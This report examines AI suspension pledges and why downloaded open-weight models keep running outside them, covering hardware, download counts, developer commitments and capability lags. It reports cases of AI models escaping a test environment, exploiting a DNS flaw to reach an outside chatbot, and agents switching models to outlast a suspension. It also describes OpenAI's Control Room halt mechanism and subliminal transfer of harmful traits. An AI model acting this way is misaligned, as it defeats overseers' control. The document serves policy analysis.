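# AI suspension pledges and the open-weight models they leave running

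## What a suspension pledge is and why downloaded models fall outside it

A suspension pledge is an AI developer's promise to stop running or offering a system that customers already use if stated conditions arise. The condition could be a finding by outside evaluators that the model hides its actions from its developer's monitors, or evidence that criminals are using it to break into hospital computers. A reciprocal pledge binds each signatory only if the others suspend too. Companies have reason to prefer that form, since a developer that suspends its product alone loses customers to its competitors.

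A developer can switch off only the copies of a model that it controls. For some models, that means every copy. But developers also publish models as files that anyone can download, and those copies run on machines in companies, universities and homes with no connection to the developer. If several companies suspended their systems together, the downloaded copies would keep running, which limits what a suspension can achieve.

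### Weights and copies

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, usually billions of them, stored in ordinary computer files. To run the model, a computer loads the weights into its chips' memory and combines them with the user's text through many multiplications and additions, producing the answer one small piece at a time. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can do this using free software. A chatbot service adds accounts, filters and billing, but the model runs without them.

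The developer of a closed model keeps the weights or shares them only with hosts it has chosen, and users reach the model only through a service. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, so a customer sends text to Anthropic, or to a cloud company that Anthropic has authorised, and receives text back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. A model is still open-weight if its licence forbids certain uses.

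People who hold the weights can also alter them. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, which changes its weights and behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters, and someone else might fine-tune the same model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from about 140 gigabytes to about 35, which fits on a well-equipped desktop computer, though usually with some loss of quality.

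Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to improve several smaller models from Meta and Alibaba, then released the resulting models. Distillation doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights, so an open-weight model can gain some of a closed model's ability. Suspending the closed model prevents further training on new outputs but doesn't affect models already trained on old ones.

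### Stopping training, delaying release, ending internal use, switching off

News reports often use the word "pause" for four different promises. One is a promise to stop training, which halts work on new or improved models but leaves the developer's existing products running. Another is a promise to delay a release, which keeps a finished model from customers, though the developer's own staff may go on using it.

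A promise to stop internal use takes the model away from the developer's own staff as well. That can matter a good deal for safety, because employees often give a model wide access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a stage at which staff use a new model in their daily work before its release. At that stage the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, according to a detailed Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

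Finally, a developer can promise to switch off a deployed system, withdrawing a product that people have built into their work. Only this kind of promise is a suspension pledge. It disrupts customers' work more than the other promises do, and it changes the position of open-weight models much more abruptly. During a training pause, the closed models stay in service, so users have no reason to move to open-weight models until those catch up. Once the closed models are switched off, the best open-weight model immediately becomes the best model that most people can get, however far behind it was the day before.

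### What a developer does when it suspends a model

To suspend a closed model, its developer first disables user accounts and the digital keys that customers' software uses to send requests, and tells any authorised cloud company to do the same. It then stops the servers, which clears the weights from the chips' memory. Finally, it tightly restricts access to the stored weights so that no employee or intruder can restart the model before the developer decides to resume. If the weights have never leaked, no copy is then running anywhere.

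OpenAI has built part of this machinery for its research work, with a system called Control Room. Its *Safety* page dates the announcement to 9 November 2026. 日本時事新聞 reports that a research job's model output stops within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The infrastructure that runs the models checks that a job has permission to run before producing output, so the halt works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The servers store the result of this check for a short time, which accounts for the 35 seconds, and OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room breaks down, output from frontier research jobs also stops.

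A downloaded copy of an open-weight model contains no such check. Revoking access does nothing, because the person running the copy has no account to disable. Shutting down the developer's servers ends only the developer's own service. Other people's machines keep running the model, and the developer usually has no list of where they are. Securing the weights doesn't help either, because every download is already a complete copy. The developer can make the model harder to find by deleting the files from Hugging Face, the site where most open-weight developers publish, but anyone who kept a copy can upload it again. A developer that chose a licence such as Apache 2.0 also has little legal recourse, because the licence grants its copyright permissions irrevocably.

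Publishing weights is therefore irreversible, unlike launching a closed service. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can add a filter, retrain the model or withdraw it the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone delete the old one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) covers open-weight models in a separate chapter from technical safeguards and monitoring. This separation makes sense because filters and monitoring protect the public only if whoever runs the model keeps them switched on.

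A hosting company can shut down the downloaded copies it sells access to, and the owner of a machine can always turn it off, but a pledge between closed developers binds neither of them. Copies of a closed model could also end up outside the pledge if someone stole its weights, so any suspension procedure should include securing the weights.

### What developers had promised or done by December 2026

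The oldest relevant text is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each company agreed to publish a framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that threshold. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk low enough. The text contains no shutdown procedure, though this promise could be read as a duty to withdraw a system already in use. Each company sets its own thresholds, and its obligations do not depend on what the others do. The text treats weights as something to protect from theft and makes no provision for published ones, although Meta and the French company Mistral AI, which both publish weights, signed it.

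Many companies later wrote such frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated one in 2025, and say most risk management initiatives are still voluntary.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is the most prominent joint text since Seoul. President Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general, as *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains. The accord's central provision is four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that break into outside systems.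 An internal team is to check that the controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator is to assess them, and an independent committee of the board is to oversee the whole process.

Trump called the Accord morally binding. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Basu (2026) describes it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as industry self-regulation. The Accord covers deployed systems only as things to monitor and fix. A company might decide to fix a model by switching it off, but the Accord doesn't require this. The wording in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) doesn't make one company's duties depend on another's conduct, and it doesn't mention open-weight models.

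That last omission is awkward because several signatories publish model weights themselves: Meta (Llama), Google (Gemma) and OpenAI (gpt-oss). None of them can monitor downloaded copies of these models. The companies did agree to meet regularly to update their standards, and they could use those meetings to negotiate a suspension pledge.

OpenAI has the longest record of actual pauses. In July 2026 an internal research model escaped its isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. On 18 August the company announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and scoring, for two weeks on its newest model intended for release, and had put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, the escape and early evidence that the company's coming model Astra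 might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also moving resources towards safety.

The next pause began on 20 September, after a model in training found a flaw in its environment's DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and the work stopped after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

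Most of the delay came after a person had started looking, and Control Room's 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. Anyone drafting a suspension pledge with a one-hour limit therefore has to specify whether the hour starts at detection, at the decision or at the order.

OpenAI's products stayed on the market during that pause. Basu notes that on 29 September, with training still halted, the company presented a range of new products at its developer conference, including a personal assistant. Earlier that month it had stopped new sign-ups to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, but for a commercial reason, to save computing capacity for existing subscribers, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, about three weeks after the halt ended,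 explains that the company's research settings differ from those in which customers use released models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also focuses on training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

Anthropic acted without an incident to prompt it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the main purposes were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic has also paused model launches. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it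 in research on improving later models. None of these measures switches off a model that customers already have.

| Commitment or measure | What it restricts | Reciprocal? | Deployed systems | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Development and deployment above each company's own risk threshold | No | Covered in general terms, with no shutdown procedure | No provision for published weights |
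| White House Accord, September 2026 | Nothing outright; requires controls and audits | No | Monitoring and fixing, with no duty to switch off | None in the reported wording |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Training and evaluation | No | Unaffected | None reported |
| OpenAI's Control Room, November 2026 | Research jobs, on an order to halt | No | Outside its reported scope | None reported |
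| Anthropic's measures, November 2026 | Pretraining, launches and some internal research use | No | Unaffected | None reported |

None of these is reciprocal, so a reciprocal suspension pledge would be new.

The leading companies have at least discussed acting together. Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the possibility of a voluntary safety pause coordinated with rivals. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports "collective action among frontier labs" combined with government intervention. In Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the only step Anthropic takes unilaterally is to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Shared limits on the rate of progress come later in his plan, and he warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.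 An agreement between competitors to withdraw their products on the same day would probably face the same legal difficulty.

Pacing concerns how fast companies develop new models. Amodei states that it does not mean halting training, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". These positions are compatible with a promise to switch off a particular deployed model under particular conditions, but they do not include one.

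Government review has a similar gap for open-weight models. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), a US framework for examining models before release appears to leave out the open-weight releases of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, three Chinese companies whose models come close to the best American ones. Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit their models for review.

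## Listing the copies that would keep running and which of them matter

Drafters of a suspension pledge can sort the copies it would leave running into five classes, based on who controls the machine and how the weights got there. The classes exclude closed services from companies that haven't signed, which would also keep running, because each has a single operator whom the signatories can invite to join. Copies in the five classes either have no such operator or have one that may need a customer's help to switch them off.

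| Class | Who could stop it | What outsiders can count |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models that hosts sell | The host, or the cloud company that rents it chips | Public price lists; text processed, where a marketplace publishes it |
| Copies on organisations' own or rented servers | The organisation; for rented servers, also the cloud company | Almost nothing |
| Copies on personal computers and phones | The owner | Downloads of files in formats meant for home use, a weak guide |
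| Closed models installed on customers' premises or devices | The customer; the developer too, if the contract or software allows | Nothing directly, but the developer has contracts and device figures |
| Stolen or leaked weights | Whoever holds a copy | Public re-uploads only |

Hosted copies are the easiest to find because hosts advertise. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3. When Willison (2026) wrote about the release in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to competing hosts, was already offering the model from seven providers. Moonshot's own records would miss some hosts. The hosting company Umans explains in *Kimi K3 from day zero* that it served the model from the start without a partner deal, since it needed only the weights. The licence gives Moonshot some control over large hosts, though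 smaller ones need no permission. According to Willison, a company that sells access to models and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.

Copies on organisations' own servers leave hardly any public trace. Hugging Face disclosed one of its own only because it was writing about an autonomous agent's intrusion into its systems. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), the company's staff tried to analyse the captured attack code with closed models, but safety filters blocked the work, so they used a quantized copy of the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. When an organisation rents its servers, the cloud company could also shut the copy down, although it may not know which model its customer is running.

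Usually only the owner of a personal computer or phone knows that it holds a copy. A model with 3 billion parameters takes about 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, which fits in a modern phone's memory, and it works in flight mode.

Drafters easily forget the closed models already installed on customers' machines. Google sells Gemini for installation in customers' own data centres, including ones with no internet connection, and puts a small version called Gemini Nano on Android phones. The developer knows roughly how many installations there are, so a pledge can require each signatory to hand over a list. Whether the developer can disable them remotely depends on how it built them.

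Model weights have leaked before. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that carried the files. By 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published llama.cpp, free software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop, and enthusiasts were soon sharing altered versions. A customer with a closed model installed on its own computers can also leak it within hours. In January 2024 Mistral AI confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a quantized copy of a model the company had not published.

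### Why downloads don't measure running copies

Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, has the largest published download figures. Alibaba announced in August 2026 that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, describes this as the total for the past six months, while CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) describes it as a cumulative total across all platforms. CCPIT gives about 2.045 billion downloads for Hugging Face alone in 2026. Google's models had about 418 million downloads on that site in the year, and Meta's had 227 million.

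Counts of derivatives, models made from another model, vary even more. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen. Hugging Face's report, as quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appearing each day. Alibaba may be including other platforms or using a looser definition. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of open language models, uses a stricter rule that excludes derivatives with five or fewer lifetime downloads and files that only repackage a model for home computers. If a pledge refers to "the derivatives" of a model without fixing a counting rule, the count could be off by a factor of two even without a dispute over what a derivative is.

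Download counts can also overstate how many people have copied a model. Hugging Face counts requests for particular files in a model's folder, by default a small settings file called config.json. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, this includes requests that only ask for information about the file, so the count can rise without anyone fetching the weights. The public figure also counts repeat visits by the same person separately, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. If a software company's test system loads a small model every time a programmer changes some code, it can add thousands of downloads a month. AI World notes that some users download a model repeatedly just to push it up the rankings.

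Other errors make the count too low. If a bank downloads a model once and copies it to 500 servers, Hugging Face counts one download. Lambert and Brand list this as a limitation of their data, along with cloud companies storing their own copies and the omission of other platforms, such as China's ModelScope. They still find that the available measures of usage follow the same trends as downloads, so the figures can show which model families are popular. But because some errors inflate the count and others reduce it, the figures can't be used to determine how many copies are running, or even to set an upper or lower limit.

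Download totals are also skewed toward small models. The AI Wire reports that models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, and models above 100 billion for 1%. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that converts sentences into numbers for search engines, drew 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, but it can't write text or code. Lambert and Brand exclude such models, yet language models below 10 billion parameters still account for about three quarters of the remaining downloads. The copies most likely to worry the drafter of a suspension pledge therefore make up a small share of the total, and no model published in 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded.

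Better counts exist. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used deduplicated internal records from Hugging Face, going back to June 2020. Any organisation that publishes models on the site can also buy anonymised logs of each request for its own files. Moonshot or Alibaba could use these logs to estimate how many separate parties fetched each of their models, and someone drafting a pledge could ask them to share the estimates.

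An open-weight developer would achieve little by deleting its own pages. Home users mostly run models in a file format called GGUF, and in the same data, Qwen itself published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models on Hugging Face.

### How much hardware a copy needs

The memory that a model's weights need is simple to work out:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

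Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at 4 bits each it would take up 1.4 terabytes (2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8). The published files come to 1.56 terabytes. According to Runpod, a company that rents out chips, they are larger because Moonshot stored only part of the model at 4 bits and the rest at 16, and added scaling numbers that the compressed parts need. This brings the average to about 4.5 bits per parameter. Moonshot trained the model to work at this precision, so users don't have to compress it after downloading.

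Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its weights are in separate blocks ("experts") and it uses only some of them at a time. For each token, a piece of text roughly the length of a short word, it picks 16 of 896 blocks. About 104 billion parameters take part in producing each token, according to Moonshot's model card on Hugging Face. This makes the model faster to run but not smaller, since all the blocks have to be available in case the next token uses different ones.

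The chips also need memory for a working record of every conversation in progress. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has 2,304 gigabytes, enough for the weights plus about 740 gigabytes for conversations. A server with eight of the older B200 chips has 1,536 gigabytes, which Spheron, another rental company, calculates is about 25 gigabytes too little for the weights alone. vLLM is a popular free program that runs models, and its release guide, *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), recommends eight B300s or eight of AMD's MI355X chips. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* notes that Moonshot itself recommends at least 64 chips, a setup that suits a business with many customers better than a single user.

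Renting the hardware to run such a model costs far less than building the model. In November 2026 Spheron charged $53.92 an hour, or about $39,000 a month, for the eight-chip B300 server, on terms that let Spheron interrupt the rental. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 at $64 an hour on 32 H100s, which are two generations old. The model was answering questions eleven minutes after Hyperstack started the software.

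OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs much less hardware. Its 117 billion parameters take up about 59 gigabytes at 4 bits each, plus a few more because OpenAI kept some parts at higher precision. It fits on one 80-gigabyte H100, which costs $2 an hour at Hyperstack's rate.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights | Hardware that can hold it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 8 B300s or 32 H100s | $54 to $70 an hour to rent |
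| GLM-5.2 | 743 billion | 418 GB at 4 bits | One Mac Studio with 512 GB, barely | Above the $5,499 base price |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | Just over 60 GB | One 80 GB chip | About $2 an hour to rent |
| A mid-sized Qwen model | 27 billion | 17 GB | A laptop with 32 GB | The price of a good laptop |

Apple updated its Mac Studio desktop computer in August 2026, and Pinggy, a networking company, worked out which models fit on the largest version. Willison has run the Qwen model on his own laptop.

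People have also run Kimi K3 on private hardware, but slowly. MindStudio describes a cluster of four Mac Studios, costing about $16,000 each, on which the model built a working web application in about four hours. A cloud service given the same instructions took 15 minutes, but it used different models, so hardware explains only part of the gap. On a single workstation, the model produced 0.23 tokens a second, according to 0dev's *Running the 2.8T Kimi-k3 Model Locally via llama.cpp*. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes over an hour.

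Nobody publishes a count of the people who own each kind of machine. Computers with 32 gigabytes of memory are common among gamers and programmers, so probably tens of millions of people own one. A desktop with 512 gigabytes is a specialist purchase, and a reasonable guess is tens of thousands of owners worldwide. Eight-chip B300 servers belong mainly to cloud companies, AI developers, governments and large firms. For a model the size of Kimi K3, ownership matters less than rental, because anyone with a credit card can rent the hardware to run it for $54 an hour. Rental companies are therefore among the few parties able to stop copies of the largest models, but they can't stop the smaller ones that people run at home.

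The boundary also moves over time. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best AI by a year or less.

### A defect found in one model

Which copies matter depends on why the signatories are suspending a model. Suppose evaluators discover that a closed model leaves a security hole whenever it writes a certain kind of login page. Switching it off deals with the problem even if unrelated open-weight models keep running, because they don't have the flaw. They may also help by giving customers something to use in the meantime. The copies that matter are those of models that got the flaw from the suspended one.

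If the faulty model is open-weight, its quantized and fine-tuned versions start from the same weights and will often keep the defect. A closed model is more likely to pass on the defect through distillation. If another developer trains a model on outputs that include the bad login pages, that model learns to write them too, however different the two models' designs are. A careful developer could filter out the bad examples, but only after somebody has discovered what to look for.

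Traits can also pass through outputs that look harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Number lists from a model that had learned harmful behaviour from insecure code also passed on some of that behaviour, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

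The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different originals. The paper's mathematical explanation is that when two models start from the same weights, a small training step that brings one model's outputs closer to the other's also moves its weights toward the other's, whatever the outputs are about. An open-weight model that a separate company built from scratch and then trained on, say, Claude's answers would probably pick up Claude's visible mistakes but not its hidden dispositions. This is an inference from fairly small experiments, so it would be unwise to rest a pledge on it alone.

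Outsiders don't know how much distillation from closed models takes place. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) cites Anthropic's reports of tracing large-scale copying to Chinese developers, but finds no way to establish its extent. scaling01 also notes that a developer can use a stronger model just to grade a weaker one's answers. A blind spot in the grader could then carry over to the weaker model even if none of the grader's text entered the training data.

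A drafter can avoid much of this uncertainty by having the pledge require the suspending company to share the test that exposed the defect. If the test would help attackers, the company would share it only with trusted evaluators at first. Anyone with the test can run it on open-weight models, without asking their developers, to find out which ones have the defect.

### A danger shared by every model above some capability

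Unrelated copies matter most when the danger comes from what a model can do. If the signatories suspend all their models that can do some harmful thing, but an open-weight model can do it too, anyone with the hardware to run that model can still use it for that.

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. The researchers did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. A pledge to withdraw closed models because they can do the same would remove a convenient way of getting such attacks, but GLM-5.3 would remain a cheap one. In an earlier case, OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b's practical knowledge of laboratory work relevant to biological weapons before releasing the model in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for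 Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the model, which fits on a $2-an-hour chip, scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model.

The pledge can still work as long as its threshold is above the capabilities of the best open-weight model. Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models in hacking. Removing the strongest models also has some value where harm grows with capability, even though weaker models can do part of the damage.

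The number of copies hardly matters if one group with one copy could cause a catastrophe. In that case, private copies deserve more attention than hosted ones, because a host can at least look for suspicious requests. Slow hardware protects against only some kinds of misuse. A long hacking campaign would fail at 0.23 tokens a second, but somebody who wants a few pages of laboratory advice can wait overnight for them.

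### An attack in progress by running agents

An agent is a model connected to a program that gives it tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and repeatedly prompts it for the next step. Each step requires new output from the model, so if agents running on a closed model are attacking a power company, suspending that model halts them at their next request. Open-weight models running elsewhere don't change this in the first few minutes.

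Whoever controls the agents can then connect them to another model. Moonshot states in its Hugging Face model card that Kimi K3's service accepts requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats. Switching may take little more than a new address, model name and access key, and an agent with money and broad permissions might do it without help. Suspension in this case delays the attackers, which gives defenders time to disconnect systems and change passwords. The length of the delay depends on how well the attackers have prepared.

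Speed now decides which copies matter. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports results for a setup that gives each user 50 tokens a second. At that speed, an agent can write a million tokens in under six hours, while the workstation would need 50 days. Attackers who lose their closed model will want hosted copies or powerful rented servers, so the companies that provide them belong on the emergency call list.

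If the attacking agents already run on an open-weight model, suspending closed models doesn't affect them and takes tools away from the defenders. Hugging Face's staff fell back on GLM-5.2 because closed models would not help them study an attack. The first step in an emergency pledge should therefore be to identify which model the agents run on. Other models should be suspended only if there is evidence that the attack has moved to them.

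### A general slowdown

Signatories might also suspend to slow everything down, for example because AI is changing workplaces faster than governments can respond. Open-weight copies then weaken the suspension in proportion to the work that moves to them, but don't cancel it. Copies run by hosts and large organisations matter because one server can handle many people's work, while a hobbyist with a cluster of Macs makes no difference. SemiAnalysis measured about 6,000 tokens a second per B300 chip with Kimi K3, counting both tokens read and tokens written.

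Hosts of open-weight models would need more servers to take on the closed models' customers, so the supply of chips limits how many can switch. But the suspended companies would have a great many idle servers, and a cloud company might rent these to the hosts the same week. A drafter who wants a real slowdown should specify what happens to that hardware.

For the narrower aim of slowing AI research, the copies that matter are those good enough to help researchers. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 is already among the best models at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Laboratories that lost access to closed models could use it for the research that the signatories had hoped to delay.

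## Measuring how capable the remaining models are and how soon they catch up

A suspension's effect depends partly on how far the remaining models trail the suspended ones and for how long. Researchers express that gap in points on a capability index or in months. The two figures can imply very different deadlines for the same models.

### What a point means, and what a month means

Many of the estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Epoch AI estimates a capability for every model, and a difficulty and a slope for every benchmark. It picks the values that best reproduce the models' actual results under this formula:

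expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a slightly better model scores much higher. Models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, though Epoch AI requires at least four results for each model.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Ten points should represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. If that still holds, a model 8 points behind another has a time horizon about a third as long.

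The gap in points is the best closed model's score minus the best open-weight model's score on the same day. The gap in months is the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score.

The gap between an open-weight model and the best closed model can be measured in points or in months. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, the two measures agreed at first and later diverged. Kimi K3 scores 157.3 (90% interval 154.7 to 159.7) in Epoch AI's September 2026 table. When Moonshot announced it on 16 July, the best closed model in the table was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, about 5 points higher. The first closed model to beat 157.3 was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out on 5 March, 4.4 months before Kimi K3. The best closed score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a 5-point gain also takes 4.4 months.

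By November the gap in points no longer matched the gap in months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the closed record of 174 on 9 November, about 17 points above Kimi K3, the highest-scoring open-weight model in the September table. At the usual rate, 17 points is more than 14 months of progress, yet only 8 months had passed since GPT-5.4 Pro. Fable 5.2 had jumped ahead of the trend, which Epoch AI had projected to reach 168 by mid-November. Such a jump immediately widens the gap in points but not the gap in months, which depends only on when closed models passed the open-weight model's score.

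The 17-point gap is uncertain for two reasons. Epoch AI re-estimates every score when it adds data, so scores from different dates don't quite match. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 in the September table and 152 in Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a later page that lists 173 as the best score of any model. The September table also leaves out newer open-weight models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Between DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3, the best open-weight score rose by about 12 points a year. If it has kept that pace, it is now near 162 and the gap is about 12 points. Anyone drafting a pledge in December 2026 should therefore allow for a gap of 12 to 17 points, and take both scores from the same day's table when setting a number in the text.

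### Estimates of the general lag

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of the general lag is the most careful one, and covers 1 January to 28 May. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. On average, the best open-weight model was 4 months behind. The average gap in points was 8, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11.

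At 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take 7 months, not 4. Most of the difference comes from the generous rule for ties, which counts an open-weight model as level when it is probably slightly worse. When the researchers required the open-weight model's central score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to 6 months. For a pledge, 4 months is the better estimate of the earliest plausible catch-up, and 6 months is the better estimate of when an open-weight model is more likely than not to match the closed one.

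In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated a slightly smaller gap, averaging 3 months and about 7 points since January 2023. Epoch AI has also found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Chinese companies now make most of the leading open-weight models, but in 2023 and early 2024 the best ones often came from elsewhere.

These figures probably make open-weight models look more capable than they are. A developer can train on a public benchmark's questions, or on very similar ones, and Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively than closed-model developers do. Private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, are harder to prepare for.

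Measured one benchmark at a time, open-weight models lag further behind closed models on private benchmarks than on public ones. On each of 17 benchmarks, researchers set score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model to pass each threshold and the first open-weight model to do so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them 4.3 months later. In 2026 the lag was roughly 8 to 10 months on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones. Both lags were shortest around R1's release and have grown since.

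That result is based on about 110 crossings and a good deal of judgment. Few benchmarks are run on every important model, so someone has to judge whether the first open-weight model recorded as passing was really the first that could have. Private testers also tend to run open-weight models through outside hosts to keep their questions from the developers, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score, which could account for part of the longer lag on private benchmarks. But developers train on the kinds of tasks that both public and private benchmarks contain, so the lag in everyday work could be even longer.

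### Kimi K3 looks different on different tests

Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index when Moonshot announced it, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the earlier open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 51 and 44. scaling01 calculates that Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind the American frontier on this index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI.

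The indexes differ because they measure different things. Agent work and short programming tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which scaling01 considers a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general capability. A gap of only a few months on this index can also be a large gap in points. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found in June that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, though Fable 5 already scored 9 points higher.

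Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks it chose. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested hacking, biology or the handling of long documents. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. In a public contest for designing web pages, Kimi K3 beat every other model, including Fable 5.

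Calling a model "as capable as the suspended model" requires naming the test used to compare them. If the signatories suspend a model because it helps people design viruses, Kimi K3's skill at building web pages is irrelevant, and none of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks is relevant to virus design.

### The lag in hacking

The evidence is better for hacking than for any other dangerous capability. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its Cyber ECI, was 6 to 7 months behind on that index. The Cyber ECI adds many security benchmarks to those in the general ECI.

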